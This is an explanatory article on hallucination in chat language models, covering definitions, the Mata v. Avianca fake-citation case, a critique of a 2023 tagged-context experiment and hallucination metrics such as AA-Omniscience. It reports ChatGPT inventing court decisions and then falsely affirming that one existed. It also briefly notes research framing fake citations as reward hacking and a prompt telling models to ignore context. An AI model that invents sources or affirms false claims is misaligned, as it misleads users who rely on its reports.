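# Hallucination in chat-style language models: measuring it, supplying context and flagging out-of-domain answers

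## What hallucination is and when a question is out of domain

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is content that a language model states as fact without support from reliable knowledge or from the text supplied to it. Fiction that a user has asked for does not count, because the model does not present it as fact. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce false dates, quotations, book titles, court decisions and web addresses, usually in the same tone as their true statements. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the research, point out that earlier and weaker models often produced plain nonsense, which readers could easily spot. Modern models write well, which makes their errors harder to see.

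### How a chat model produces text

A chat model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the instructions, the user's question and any part of the answer already written, then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program running the model picks one of these tokens, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

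The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the network predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, and adjust its internal numbers to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it responds to questions rather than just continuing documents. The network also learns facts during training. For example, "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" so often in the training text that the network gives "Paris" nearly all the probability.

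A language model generates text using P(next token | text so far), the probability of a token given the text before it, and does not directly compute the probability that the finished sentence is true. Where the training text covered a fact thinly or not at all, the model still produces a full set of probabilities and favors tokens that fit the form of an answer. For example, a citation to an American court decision has a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations can fill every slot with something of the right kind even when the decision does not exist.

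Alansari and Luqman attribute factual hallucination to the probabilistic way models generate text, which favours coherence and fluency over correctness. That seems to explain how fluent text can be false. It explains less well why a model answers at all, since "I don't know" is also fluent. One theory is that the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing. Many assistants now search the web or write out some reasoning before they answer. Both change the text that the network continues, often for the better, but the network still generates its answer one token at a time.

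### Two standards for judging an answer

Alansari and Luqman define hallucination as fluent output that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition contains two tests, and an answer can pass one but fail the other. The first is factuality, which is whether the answer agrees with the facts about the world. The second is faithfulness, which is whether the answer agrees with the context, the source text given in the prompt along with the question.

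In an example adapted from the survey, the model's answer passes the first test and fails the second. The context names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and gives no other facts about her. A user asks who wrote the novel, and the model answers that Austen did and that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Austen did finish a first version that year, so the answer agrees with the world, but the date is not in the context. The opposite happens when the context is a travel brochure that gives Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A model that answers "Jeddah" follows its context but is factually wrong.

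(The research literature also uses the words intrinsic and extrinsic here. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, as "Charles Dickens" would in the Austen example. An extrinsic one adds something that the source text can neither confirm nor refute, true or not, like the 1797 date.)

Under the definition at the head of this section, neither the 1797 date nor the Jeddah answer is a hallucination, because each has support from one side. Other definitions count one or both, so two testers can get different totals from the same answers. The tester has to choose a definition before counting, and the sensible choice depends on how the answers will be used. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's record will assume that everything in it comes from the record, so a true addition that the record doesn't support is a fault, though such an addition would be harmless in a pub quiz.

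The Jeddah example also shows a limit of supplying context. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, tested supplied text as a remedy for hallucination, and they concede that it gives no protection when the text itself contains false material. They argue that the problem is then how to judge search results, which people understand better than the hidden contents of a model's training data. That is a fair point, but someone still has to judge the results.

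### Two senses of "out of domain"

Models are most likely to invent things when a question is out of domain, meaning that it falls outside the information available to them. The phrase has two senses because that information can come from a model's training or from its context.

Feldman and colleagues used both kinds of question in their experiment on OpenAI's models. For the first kind, they took sections of a book on computational sociology that Feldman had published in May 2023, too late to be in the training data of any model they tested. One question was how technology could introduce "diversity injection techniques" into social networks. A model that wasn't given the book's text had no access to the book's answer and could only make one up.

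Publication dates are a convenient way to find such questions. A model trained before the book came out never trained on it, but may still be able to answer, since a lot of older writing deals with social networks and some of it may lead to the same answer. A model trained more recently may have the book in its training data, and the same question would then test something else.

A question on a familiar topic can still be out of domain. Feldman and colleagues included dating as a topic on which the models would have had plenty of training text, yet their sample question asks what precautions Sara McCorquodale advises women to take when meeting strangers on dates. One named person's advice appears much less often in the training text than dating in general does, so it is better to ask whether a particular question is in domain than whether its topic is.

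For the second sense of "out of domain", Feldman and colleagues paired questions with unrelated text, which is called mismatched context. One pair combined a question about how the queen moves in chess with a text about continents. GPT-4 replied that the context gave no information about the queen's range of movement, which is the right response if the answer must come from the context. If the model may also use its own knowledge, the right response is to explain how the queen moves, an elementary rule that GPT-4 very probably learned in training. Whether a question is out of domain in this sense therefore depends on the instruction, and a test with a vague instruction cannot mark the answers fairly.

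A question can also be out of domain in one sense but not the other. The sociology question is outside the model's training but, when paired with the right section of the book, inside its context. This combination is the main reason for supplying context.

Choosing the right text by hand is practical for a test, but not for a service with thousands of users. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the choice by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and giving them to the model as context. This helps, but when the search returns poor results, the model is again answering a chess question from a text about continents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products built on RAG. Those products are older than today's models, so the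 figures are evidence that RAG can fail, but weaker evidence of how often it fails now.

A tag is an identifier inserted in the context, such as "(source 3626)", that the model can repeat in its answer to show which passage it used. Models often give URLs (web addresses) when a user asks for sources, and a program can request each one and record whether a page comes back. This makes dead URLs an attractive proxy for invented facts, a proxy being something easy to count that stands in for what one wants to measure. An abstention is a refusal or a response such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. Abstentions are desirable on out-of-domain questions, but not on questions the model could have answered correctly.

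### *Mata v. Avianca* and the count of court cases

The best-known example of hallucination in practical use comes from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to respond with federal decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research subscription had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a sort of super search engine.

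In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the Manhattan federal judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned Schwartz, his law firm and the colleague who had signed the filing. Castel's order describes the exchange with ChatGPT prompt by prompt. Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it produced a general discussion that reached the conclusion he wanted but cited no case law. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them, but six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist.

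One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the expected parts of a court decision, including a docket number, a citation to a real law report and a panel of three real judges. But the docket number and citation belonged to other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court of appeals. Castel described the legal analysis as gibberish. When Schwartz finally asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases. This reply was weak evidence that the case existed, because it came from running the same network again.

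Schwartz had given ChatGPT no court decisions to work from, so its answers could only be judged by whether they matched the facts, which a simple lookup could check. He admitted at the hearing that he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but had stood by it in court papers anyway.

A lookup would have missed some of the other errors. The invented *Varghese* opinion also cited real decisions, under their correct names and citations, for things they do not contain. One of them, cited as authority on bankruptcy, is a ruling about sanctions for attorney misconduct. Catching these errors requires checking content support, which is whether the cited source contains what the model attributes to it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) was written for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free citation lookup. It acknowledges that somebody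 still has to read the case after the tool confirms that it exists.

Courts have seen many such cases since. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, covers decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes on his own judgment. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* records a $5,000 fine and an order to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. In a case that Charlotin dates to July 2025, a lawyer who had been ordered to explain an earlier filing submitted a false quotation from *Mata*.

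The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks reports, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The quarterly figures have nonetheless fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to the date of Robert's article. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models. He may well be right, but the most recent figures could still rise, because the fourth quarter was only a little over half gone and some decisions reach a database like this late.

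These numbers count decisions in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. They come without a total number of filings to divide by, so they don't give a rate. Charlotin himself does not think there are very many cases. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate directly on a dataset of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that they found no spike in invalid case citations, and that the first reason they offer is that humans are bad at citation too. Lawyers were getting citations wrong long before ChatGPT existed, so an invalid citation is only a rough sign that a model invented it. The same is true of dead web addresses, since pages also disappear for ordinary reasons.

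To measure hallucination in a chat model, a tester first decides what counts as a hallucination and whether a proxy is good enough. To get a baseline, the tester asks the model questions without context and records how often it makes things up. The tester then adds context and asks the same questions again, checks whether the sources cited in the answers exist and then whether they support the answers, and flags any answers that are still unsupported.

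## A 2023 experiment that combined URLs, context and tags

Feldman and colleagues posted their experiment on 9 June 2023, about two weeks before Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case they gave as a reason for the work. They wanted a program to recognize when a model was answering without a good basis. Their experiment covers most of the procedure just described. They reported enough counts for a reader to test their conclusions, and some of those conclusions do not follow from the counts.

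### Questions, contexts and tags

Feldman and colleagues used summaries of Wikipedia articles for six topics (France, chess, the solar system, dating, continents and the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*) and sections of Feldman's new book on computational sociology for a seventh. A script then generated questions from these texts. The researchers checked the texts against their originals and checked that the questions were relevant and made sense. Since each question came from a text, the matching text should normally contain the answer. This is close to the best case for supplying context, because a search system has to find the right passage first.

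The baseline questions varied a lot in difficulty, with some well inside the models' knowledge and others outside it. Any of the models could very probably answer "What is the capital of France?" unaided. Others were about which four attributes geologists use to define a continent, or how the reception of *To Kill a Mockingbird* had changed over time.

A program added a tag with a different four-digit number to the end of each sentence in a context. The numbers were unrelated to the content, so a model could not work them out from the subject. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a random guess would match one of the tags in a sixteen-sentence context about once in 560 tries. A matching tag is therefore good evidence that the model copied it from the prompt, though not that the tagged sentence supports the answer. The program could also remove the tags afterwards to give users clean text.

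The questions ended with the instruction "Provide details and include sources in the answer." Feldman and colleagues had found in earlier trials that this wording led models to repeat any tags in the prompt, or to attempt ordinary citations if there were none.

Feldman and colleagues ran the prompts on seven OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4-0314, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, text-davinci-003, davinci-instruct-beta and curie-instruct-beta. Only five of these may have been distinct. A plain name such as GPT-4 leads to whichever version is OpenAI's default at the time, while GPT-4-0314 and GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 are fixed versions from March 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, dates the announcement of the next versions to 13 June 2023, four days after the researchers posted their results. Each plain name therefore very probably led to the same model as its dated counterpart,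 so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo would count twice in the totals.

The experiment produced 3,430 pairs of a prompt and a response:

- 1,715 pairs had no context.
- 245 pairs had relevant context.
- 1,470 pairs had mismatched context.

The 245 relevant pairs consist of 35 questions for each of the seven model names. The 1,470 mismatched pairs are six times as many, which fits a design that combined every question with a text from each of the six other topics. The no-context total, 1,715, is seven times 245. The program seems to have asked the question without context again each time it tried a new context, so the baseline would be 35 questions run seven times on each model. Repeated runs are useful because a model can give a different answer each time, but the 1,715 responses still cover only 35 questions on seven topics, which limits how far the results generalize.

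### The baseline

To score the responses without context, a program extracted the URLs and requested each one. It counted a URL as good if the server returned code 200 (success) within two seconds, and as bad otherwise. The test is rough because a real page can be slow or refuse automated requests.

The 1,715 responses contained 2,445 unique URLs, of which 840 were good and 1,605 (66%) were bad. Every model produced more bad URLs than good ones. If the program removed repeats across the whole set of responses, it probably removed more good URLs than bad ones, which would make the bad share higher than a user would typically see. A real address, such as that of Wikipedia's article on France, is likely to recur across runs, while an invented one is more likely to change each time.

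To check whether URLs were representative of references in general, Feldman and colleagues also examined by hand the references without URLs, such as article titles, from two of the models. They confirmed 8 of the 92 such references from GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 as good and found 8 to be bad. GPT-4-0314 gave 117, with 17 good and 13 bad. Across both models, 25 of the 46 references specific enough to look up were good, or 54%, compared with 34% of the URLs. The researchers suggest that models handle the words in a title better than the fairly arbitrary characters in a web address. This is plausible, but with only 46 references, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 40% and 68%.

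The remaining 163 of the 209 references were too vague to check, often no more than "Wikipedia". Such references cannot fail the URL count, so a model could improve its score just by citing more vaguely.

Feldman and colleagues counted hallucinations by checking the links in each response, not the accuracy of the answer. Their measure therefore counts a hallucination when a response correctly names Paris but adds a dead link, and misses three invented facts in a response that cites nothing.

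### What asking for sources does

The models in this experiment could not search the web, so any URL they gave without context had to come from what they had learned in training. They were still told to give sources every time. That instruction must have caused some of the 1,605 bad URLs, and later research suggests that it caused a large share of them.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models with and without a request for references. With the request, the models produced 69,557 citations. Naser searched for these in three scholarly databases and classed between 11.4% and 56.8% of them as hallucinated, depending on the model. Without the request, his program found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that prompts induce this kind of hallucination and that it is not intrinsic to the models. That goes a little too far, because his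 program applied a stricter rule to the responses without the request. It required at least two features of a formal citation, such as an author and year together with a journal name, so it would probably have missed a lone URL. An answer without references can also contain invented facts.

Naboulsi (2026) tested the same point more rigorously in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, fixing his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, trained only to predict the next token, and others had received further training. For each model, he varied only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated ones in the further-trained models but not in the base models. The difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5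 after he added three more models.

Longer answers have more room for invention, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a longer answer but not for citations. The request for citations still had the larger effect, by 12.6 points in the analysis he specified in advance and by 28.4 points after he corrected his checking method. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is rather uncertain. He adds that models may simply be following the instruction they receive.

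*Mata v. Avianca* followed the same pattern, since the nonexistent decisions appeared only once Schwartz asked for cases. It is reasonable to include such a request in a test if users will make it too. But the resulting count measures how models respond when asked for sources, and a tester should not report it as their general rate of hallucination.

### Fewer URLs, but not better ones

Feldman and colleagues then added tagged context to the questions. The number of responses stayed the same, so the URL totals can be compared directly.

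| | No context | Tagged context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,715 | 1,715 | none |
| Good URLs | 840 | 12 | down 98.6% |
| Bad URLs | 1,605 | 36 | down 97.8% |
| All URLs | 2,445 | 48 | down 98.0% |
| Bad URLs as a share of all URLs | 66% | 75% | up 9 points |

From these figures, Feldman and colleagues conclude that a model with context was only about 2% as likely to hallucinate as one without. They divided 48 by 2,445, which counts every URL as a hallucination, including the 840 that worked. Counting only the bad URLs gives 2.2%, so the error barely changes the result.

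The larger problem is that good URLs fell just as steeply, as the models mostly stopped giving URLs. If context had made the URLs more reliable, the bad share should have fallen, but it rose from 66% to 75%. The increase could be chance, because a sample of only 48 URLs with 75% bad is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 61% to 85%. So the experiment doesn't show that context made URLs worse, but it doesn't support the idea that context made them better either.

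There is an obvious explanation for why the bad URLs stopped. The instruction asked for sources, and the model could now satisfy it without a URL by repeating a label from the context, which read "source" followed by a number. If a model made exactly the same claims with and without context, and only replaced each URL with a tag, the count of bad URLs would fall to zero while the number of false claims stayed the same. The URL count alone can't distinguish this case from a real improvement.

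Mismatched context also lowered the URL count in another way. The models usually responded to it by pointing out that the text did not match the question, and such a response has nothing to cite. Mismatched pairs made up 1,470 of the 1,715 pairs with context (86%), so most of the fall in URLs may come from responses that did not answer the question.

Feldman and colleagues do not give separate URL totals for relevant and mismatched context, so the effect of relevant context alone, which matters most in practice, is unknown. They report that 25 of the 48 URLs (52%) came from the March versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, mostly when questions about France or *To Kill a Mockingbird* were paired with an unrelated text. Those are familiar subjects, so the models probably ignored the text and drew both their answers and the URLs from what they had learned in training.

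Context probably reduces hallucination, although the 2023 URL count is poor evidence for this. The same researchers later found a large benefit when people judged the answers.

### The missing condition

As Feldman and colleagues describe it, the experiment used two kinds of prompt, a bare question and a question with tagged context. No model received context without tags, so the fall from 1,605 bad URLs to 36 cannot be divided between the context and the tags. Given the published figures, untagged context might have worked nearly as well, or models given it might have kept inventing URLs to satisfy the request for sources.

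A design that separates the effects needs four kinds of prompt, and the 2023 experiment had two of them.

| Prompt | In the 2023 experiment? | Comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | No | (starting point) |
| Question and request for sources | Yes | The request |
| The same, with untagged context | No | The context |
| The same, with tagged context | Yes | The tags |

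Someone running such a test should do the last two rows twice, once with relevant text and once with mismatched text, and report the results separately. They must also score every row the same way. Feldman and colleagues scored the baseline by URLs but the tagged responses by tags as well, and producing a good tag is different from producing a working URL. Grading whether the claims in each answer are true, or whether the text supports them, would work for all four rows.

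The extra conditions are worth including because requiring citations can change the answers themselves, and not always for the better. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on question answering with and without required citations. They scored most answers by how much the wording overlapped with a reference answer. On biomedical questions that called for a list, the score was about 31 without citations and between 42 and 48 with them, depending on how strictly the software enforced the citation format. On summary questions from ExpertQA, a collection covering 32 fields, the score was about 17 with or without citations.

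Yes/no questions from ExpertQA gave the most mixed result. The score, which here measured correct classification, was 49 without citations, 61 when the prompt only asked for them and 39 under the strictest enforcement. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn against crediting the 61 to citations, because the models often left them out on such questions. The models are small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large commercial ones, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that adding tags leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

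### The two tag failures

For the tagged responses, Feldman and colleagues used a simple rule: a response was correct if it contained at least one tag from its context. Of the 245 responses with relevant context, 244 passed. (In their text they write of 244 tagged responses with one failure among them, but their table lists 244 passes and one failure.)

The failure came from davinci-instruct-beta, one of the older models. The question was about the Wilson Cycle, the geological account of how ocean basins open and close as continents break up and collide. The context was a single sentence. The response contained no tag, so the program could not verify it. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the model had too little text to work with, but they do not report whether the answer was wrong.

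They also found one response to mismatched context that contained tags. GPT-4 replied that the text about continents did not cover the chess queen, then listed sixteen source numbers from that text. The researchers counted this as a failure because a response to an irrelevant text was not supposed to contain tags, although the answer was fine for someone relying on that text.

So the rule flagged two responses, one sound and one of unknown quality. It can also pass a response that has nothing to do with the context. When Feldman and colleagues told models to disregard the context and write a short poem about kittens, they reliably got poems with a source tag on every line. The researchers present this as a weakness against deliberate attack, but it also shows that checking for a tag is not a sufficient test on its own.

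### The history of the 98.88% figure

The number that most people take from this experiment is 98.88%. In their abstract, Feldman and colleagues write that tags let them "eliminate hallucinations in responses with 98.88% effectiveness". In the body of the paper the figure is different. There they compare 1,605 bad URLs without context with "only two such cases" under tagged context, and call this a decrease of about 99.88%. The calculation is:

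1 − 2 / 1,605 = 0.9988

The arithmetic is right, but the percentage is meaningless because it divides responses by URLs, and a response can contain several URLs or none. The 1,605 are URLs. The two cases are evidently the Wilson Cycle and queen responses, which broke the rule about tags and which nobody had counted as bad URLs. Feldman and colleagues had already counted 36 bad URLs from the tagged prompts.

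For the abstract's figure of 98.88% to be correct, 18 of the 1,605 bad URLs would have to remain, but no result in the paper is 18. The figure is most likely a typo for 99.88%. Feldman and colleagues posted only one version of the paper, so the abstract still has the lower number.

The 98.88% figure first described the removal of hallucinations, but it later took on other meanings. In *RAGged Edges*, a follow-up in which academics judged answers about their own careers, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2024) write that responses in the earlier experiment were "98.88% more likely to contain valid URLs" when the model was given context. By their own counts, however, valid URLs fell from 840 to 12.

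In their 2025 survey, Alansari and Luqman cite the experiment as showing "a remarkable success rate of 98.88% in eliminating fabricated information". They mention neither URLs nor the missing condition. Feldman and colleagues never counted fabricated statements, but a reader of the survey would reasonably assume that they had, and that nearly 99 in 100 of those statements had disappeared.

In the experiment, bad URLs fell by 97.8% when the models received tagged context, and 99.6% of responses with relevant context repeated at least one of its tags. Neither figure measures the share of hallucinations prevented.

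### How the models treated the supplied text

The tag counts do support a more modest claim, that the models mostly stayed with the text they received. When the text was relevant, they repeated a tag in 244 of 245 responses. When it was not, they did so in one of 1,470, if the researchers' count covers all the mismatched pairs, as their wording implies. The presence of a tag thus separated relevant from mismatched context almost perfectly, and a program could check for it without understanding the context or the response.

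The separation was easy in one respect, because all the mismatches were between topics as far apart as continents and chess. A failed search in real use often returns a passage on the right subject that lacks the one fact the user needs. The experiment did not deliberately include such cases. The closest example was the one-sentence context for the Wilson Cycle question, and the model gave no tag there.

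Feldman and colleagues also report that responses to mismatched context mostly stated that the text did not fit the question, though they do not give a count. This is still encouraging for 2023, because the alternative was an invented answer with invented sources. But the instruction did not limit the models to the supplied text, and on an easy question such as the capital of France, a model that pointed out the mismatch withheld an answer it almost certainly could have given. That response scores as well on the URL count as a correct answer, so a test that relies on the count can make a model look better when it answers fewer questions.

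Nobody can repeat the experiment on the same models through OpenAI's normal service. OpenAI replaced davinci-instruct-beta, curie-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 in January 2024. According to OpenAI's list, GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 followed in September 2024 and GPT-4-0314 in March 2026, and the models still available under the names GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo have a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. A new run would test different models, which may handle URLs and unsuitable text differently. But Feldman and colleagues published their code and data, and they stored each question and context with the responses, so a researcher could still grade those answers by hand to find out how many of their claims were true.

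## Measuring how often a chat model makes things up

When a tester grades a model's claims rather than its links, the result depends on the questions, whether the model can search the web, what counts as one error, who grades the answers and how abstentions affect the score. On one set of short questions, the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5 has a hallucination rate of 40% or 89%, depending only on the formula used to calculate it.

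### Which questions, and with or without search

To measure how often users will run into made-up claims, a tester needs questions like the ones those users ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's testing, first reports factuality results on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. But good models get most ordinary questions right, so telling two of them apart takes a very large sample.

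Hard questions produce more errors, so a test needs fewer of them, but the resulting error rate no longer describes everyday use. OpenAI has moved toward testing on harder prompts. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the rates on these prompts do not show how common errors are in production. The measured improvement also depends on the set. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models in the update, had an error rate more than 60% lower than its predecessor's on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

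Conversations that users flagged for errors can overstate a model's error rate. Suppose a model gets any question in a set wrong 30% of the time, at random. If a tester collects only the conversations in which it went wrong, its error rate in that collection is 100%. Running the same model on those questions again lowers the rate to 30%, although the model has not improved. A fair comparison with a new model therefore needs fresh answers from both. Even then, the collection leans toward questions that older models tend to get wrong, and it leaves out errors that users did not notice.

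A test with web search on measures the model together with its search engine, while a test with search off measures what the model retained from training. OpenAI ran some of its GPT-5 tests both ways, because ChatGPT searches by default but many developers use the models without search. A tester should normally choose the setting that the eventual users will have. But search has to be off for out-of-domain questions in the first sense, those outside the model's training, because it may well supply the missing answer.

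### Three rates from the same answers

The simplest questions to grade have one short, checkable answer. Each response is then correct, wrong or an abstention. If a model gives C correct answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions to N questions, then N = C + W + A, and there are three common ways to turn the wrong answers into a rate:

- W / N is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.
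- W / (C + W) is the share of its attempted answers that were wrong.
- W / (N − C) is the share of its failures to answer correctly that were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses W / (N − C) as its hallucination rate. The three rates can rank two models differently, as in this example with 100 questions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 80 | 40 |
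| Wrong (W) | 16 | 24 |
| Abstentions (A) | 4 | 36 |
| W / N | 16% | 24% |
| W / (C + W) | 17% | 38% |
| W / (N − C), the AA-Omniscience rate | 80% | 40% |

Model 1 gives twice as many correct answers as Model 2 and a third fewer wrong ones, so almost anyone with these 100 questions would be better off using it. Yet its AA-Omniscience rate is twice as high, because it gave wrong answers to 16 of the 20 questions it failed (80%), while Model 2 gave wrong answers to 24 of the 60 it failed (40%) and abstained on the other 36.

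A short identity connects the first rate to the third:

W / N = (N − C) / N × W / (N − C)

The share of questions a model answers wrongly (W / N) is the share it could not get right, multiplied by the fraction of those it answers anyway. This is 20% × 80% = 16% for model 1 and 60% × 40% = 24% for model 2. Model 1 has the lower W / N because it can answer more questions correctly, even though it declines less often when it can't.

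The right rate depends on what the tester wants to know. If the sample of questions is realistic, W / N estimates how often users will get a wrong answer. W / (C + W) helps a reader judge how far to trust an answer the model has given. W / (N − C) is a better guide to what will happen when questions go beyond the model's knowledge. If every test question is out of domain, C should be close to zero, so W / N and W / (N − C) will be almost the same. W / (C + W) is useless in such a test because it will be close to 100% for any model that answers at all.

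Easy questions also affect the rates differently. If the tester removes 20 questions that both models got right, model 1 has 16 wrong answers to 80 questions, and its W / N rises from 16% to 20%. Its AA-Omniscience rate stays at 80%, because correct answers are not part of the calculation. This is an advantage, since a tester cannot dilute the rate by adding easy questions. The drawback is that each model's rate is calculated over a different set of questions, those it did not answer correctly.

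A model that abstained on every question would score 0% on both W / N and W / (N − C), so any hallucination rate needs to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answered. Coverage is 96% for model 1 and 64% for model 2. Testing whether model 2 could have correctly answered some of the questions it abstained on requires a separate measure of false abstention.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports how two of the company's small models did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The older model's AA-Omniscience rate would be 99%, against 33% for the newer one.

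OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA to mean W / N, the share of all questions answered wrongly. For gpt-5-thinking, the larger reasoning model, it reports 55% correct and a hallucination rate of 40%, which leaves about 5% for abstentions. The AA-Omniscience formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, so the same results give 40 / 45, or 89%. Both figures are right, but their denominators differ, so a buyer who compared one company's 40% with another's 89% would draw the wrong conclusion.

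### AA-Omniscience in December 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, as a measure of how well a model recalls facts and recognizes gaps in its knowledge. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a program built on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

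That method makes it easy to produce thousands of questions, but some of the reference answers may be wrong. If 2% of them were, even a model that knew everything would appear to get 2% of the questions wrong. This hardly mattered when models failed most of the questions, but it matters more as their scores approach 100%.

The current version, dated October 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removes saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. This change alone lowers most models' scores, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model got worse.

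The main result is a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. It runs from −100 to 100. In the example above, model 1 would score 64 and model 2 16, which reverses their ranking by hallucination rate.

The net score also changes when guessing helps a model. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to its expected score, so answering helps only when p is above 50%. Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess can never lower the score. A tester can set a stricter threshold by subtracting k points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when p is above k / (1 + k). A penalty of 9 points, for example, sets the threshold at 90%, which might suit questions about drug doses better than film trivia.

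As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both net score and accuracy. At its highest reasoning-effort setting, it has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its next two settings rank second and third on net score, with 65 and 64. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It is a tiny model whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

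The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, is far from having the lowest hallucination rate. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it gets fewer than 5 questions in 100 wrong. But its net score cannot be above the third-place score of 64, so its accuracy cannot be much above 66%. Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least a dozen more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also several more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

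The small model's 8% shows most clearly that knowing facts and holding back from guessing are different abilities. A model of that size can store far fewer facts than the largest ones, so it must owe its place mainly to abstaining on most of the questions it cannot answer. The first version's results also showed this difference. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the more accurate models' tendency to guess.

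According to the same announcement, only three models gave more correct than wrong answers in November 2025, and the best net score was just above zero. A net score of 67 on a harder set of questions is a very large improvement in about a year.

Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, but there is little sign of that so far. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991).

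### Claims and whole responses

Most chat answers contain more than one fact. A biography of a scientist might include dates, employers, prizes and discoveries, some right and some wrong. A tester can count the share of individual claims that are wrong or the share of responses with at least one error. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains an error with probability:

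1 − (1 − p)^n

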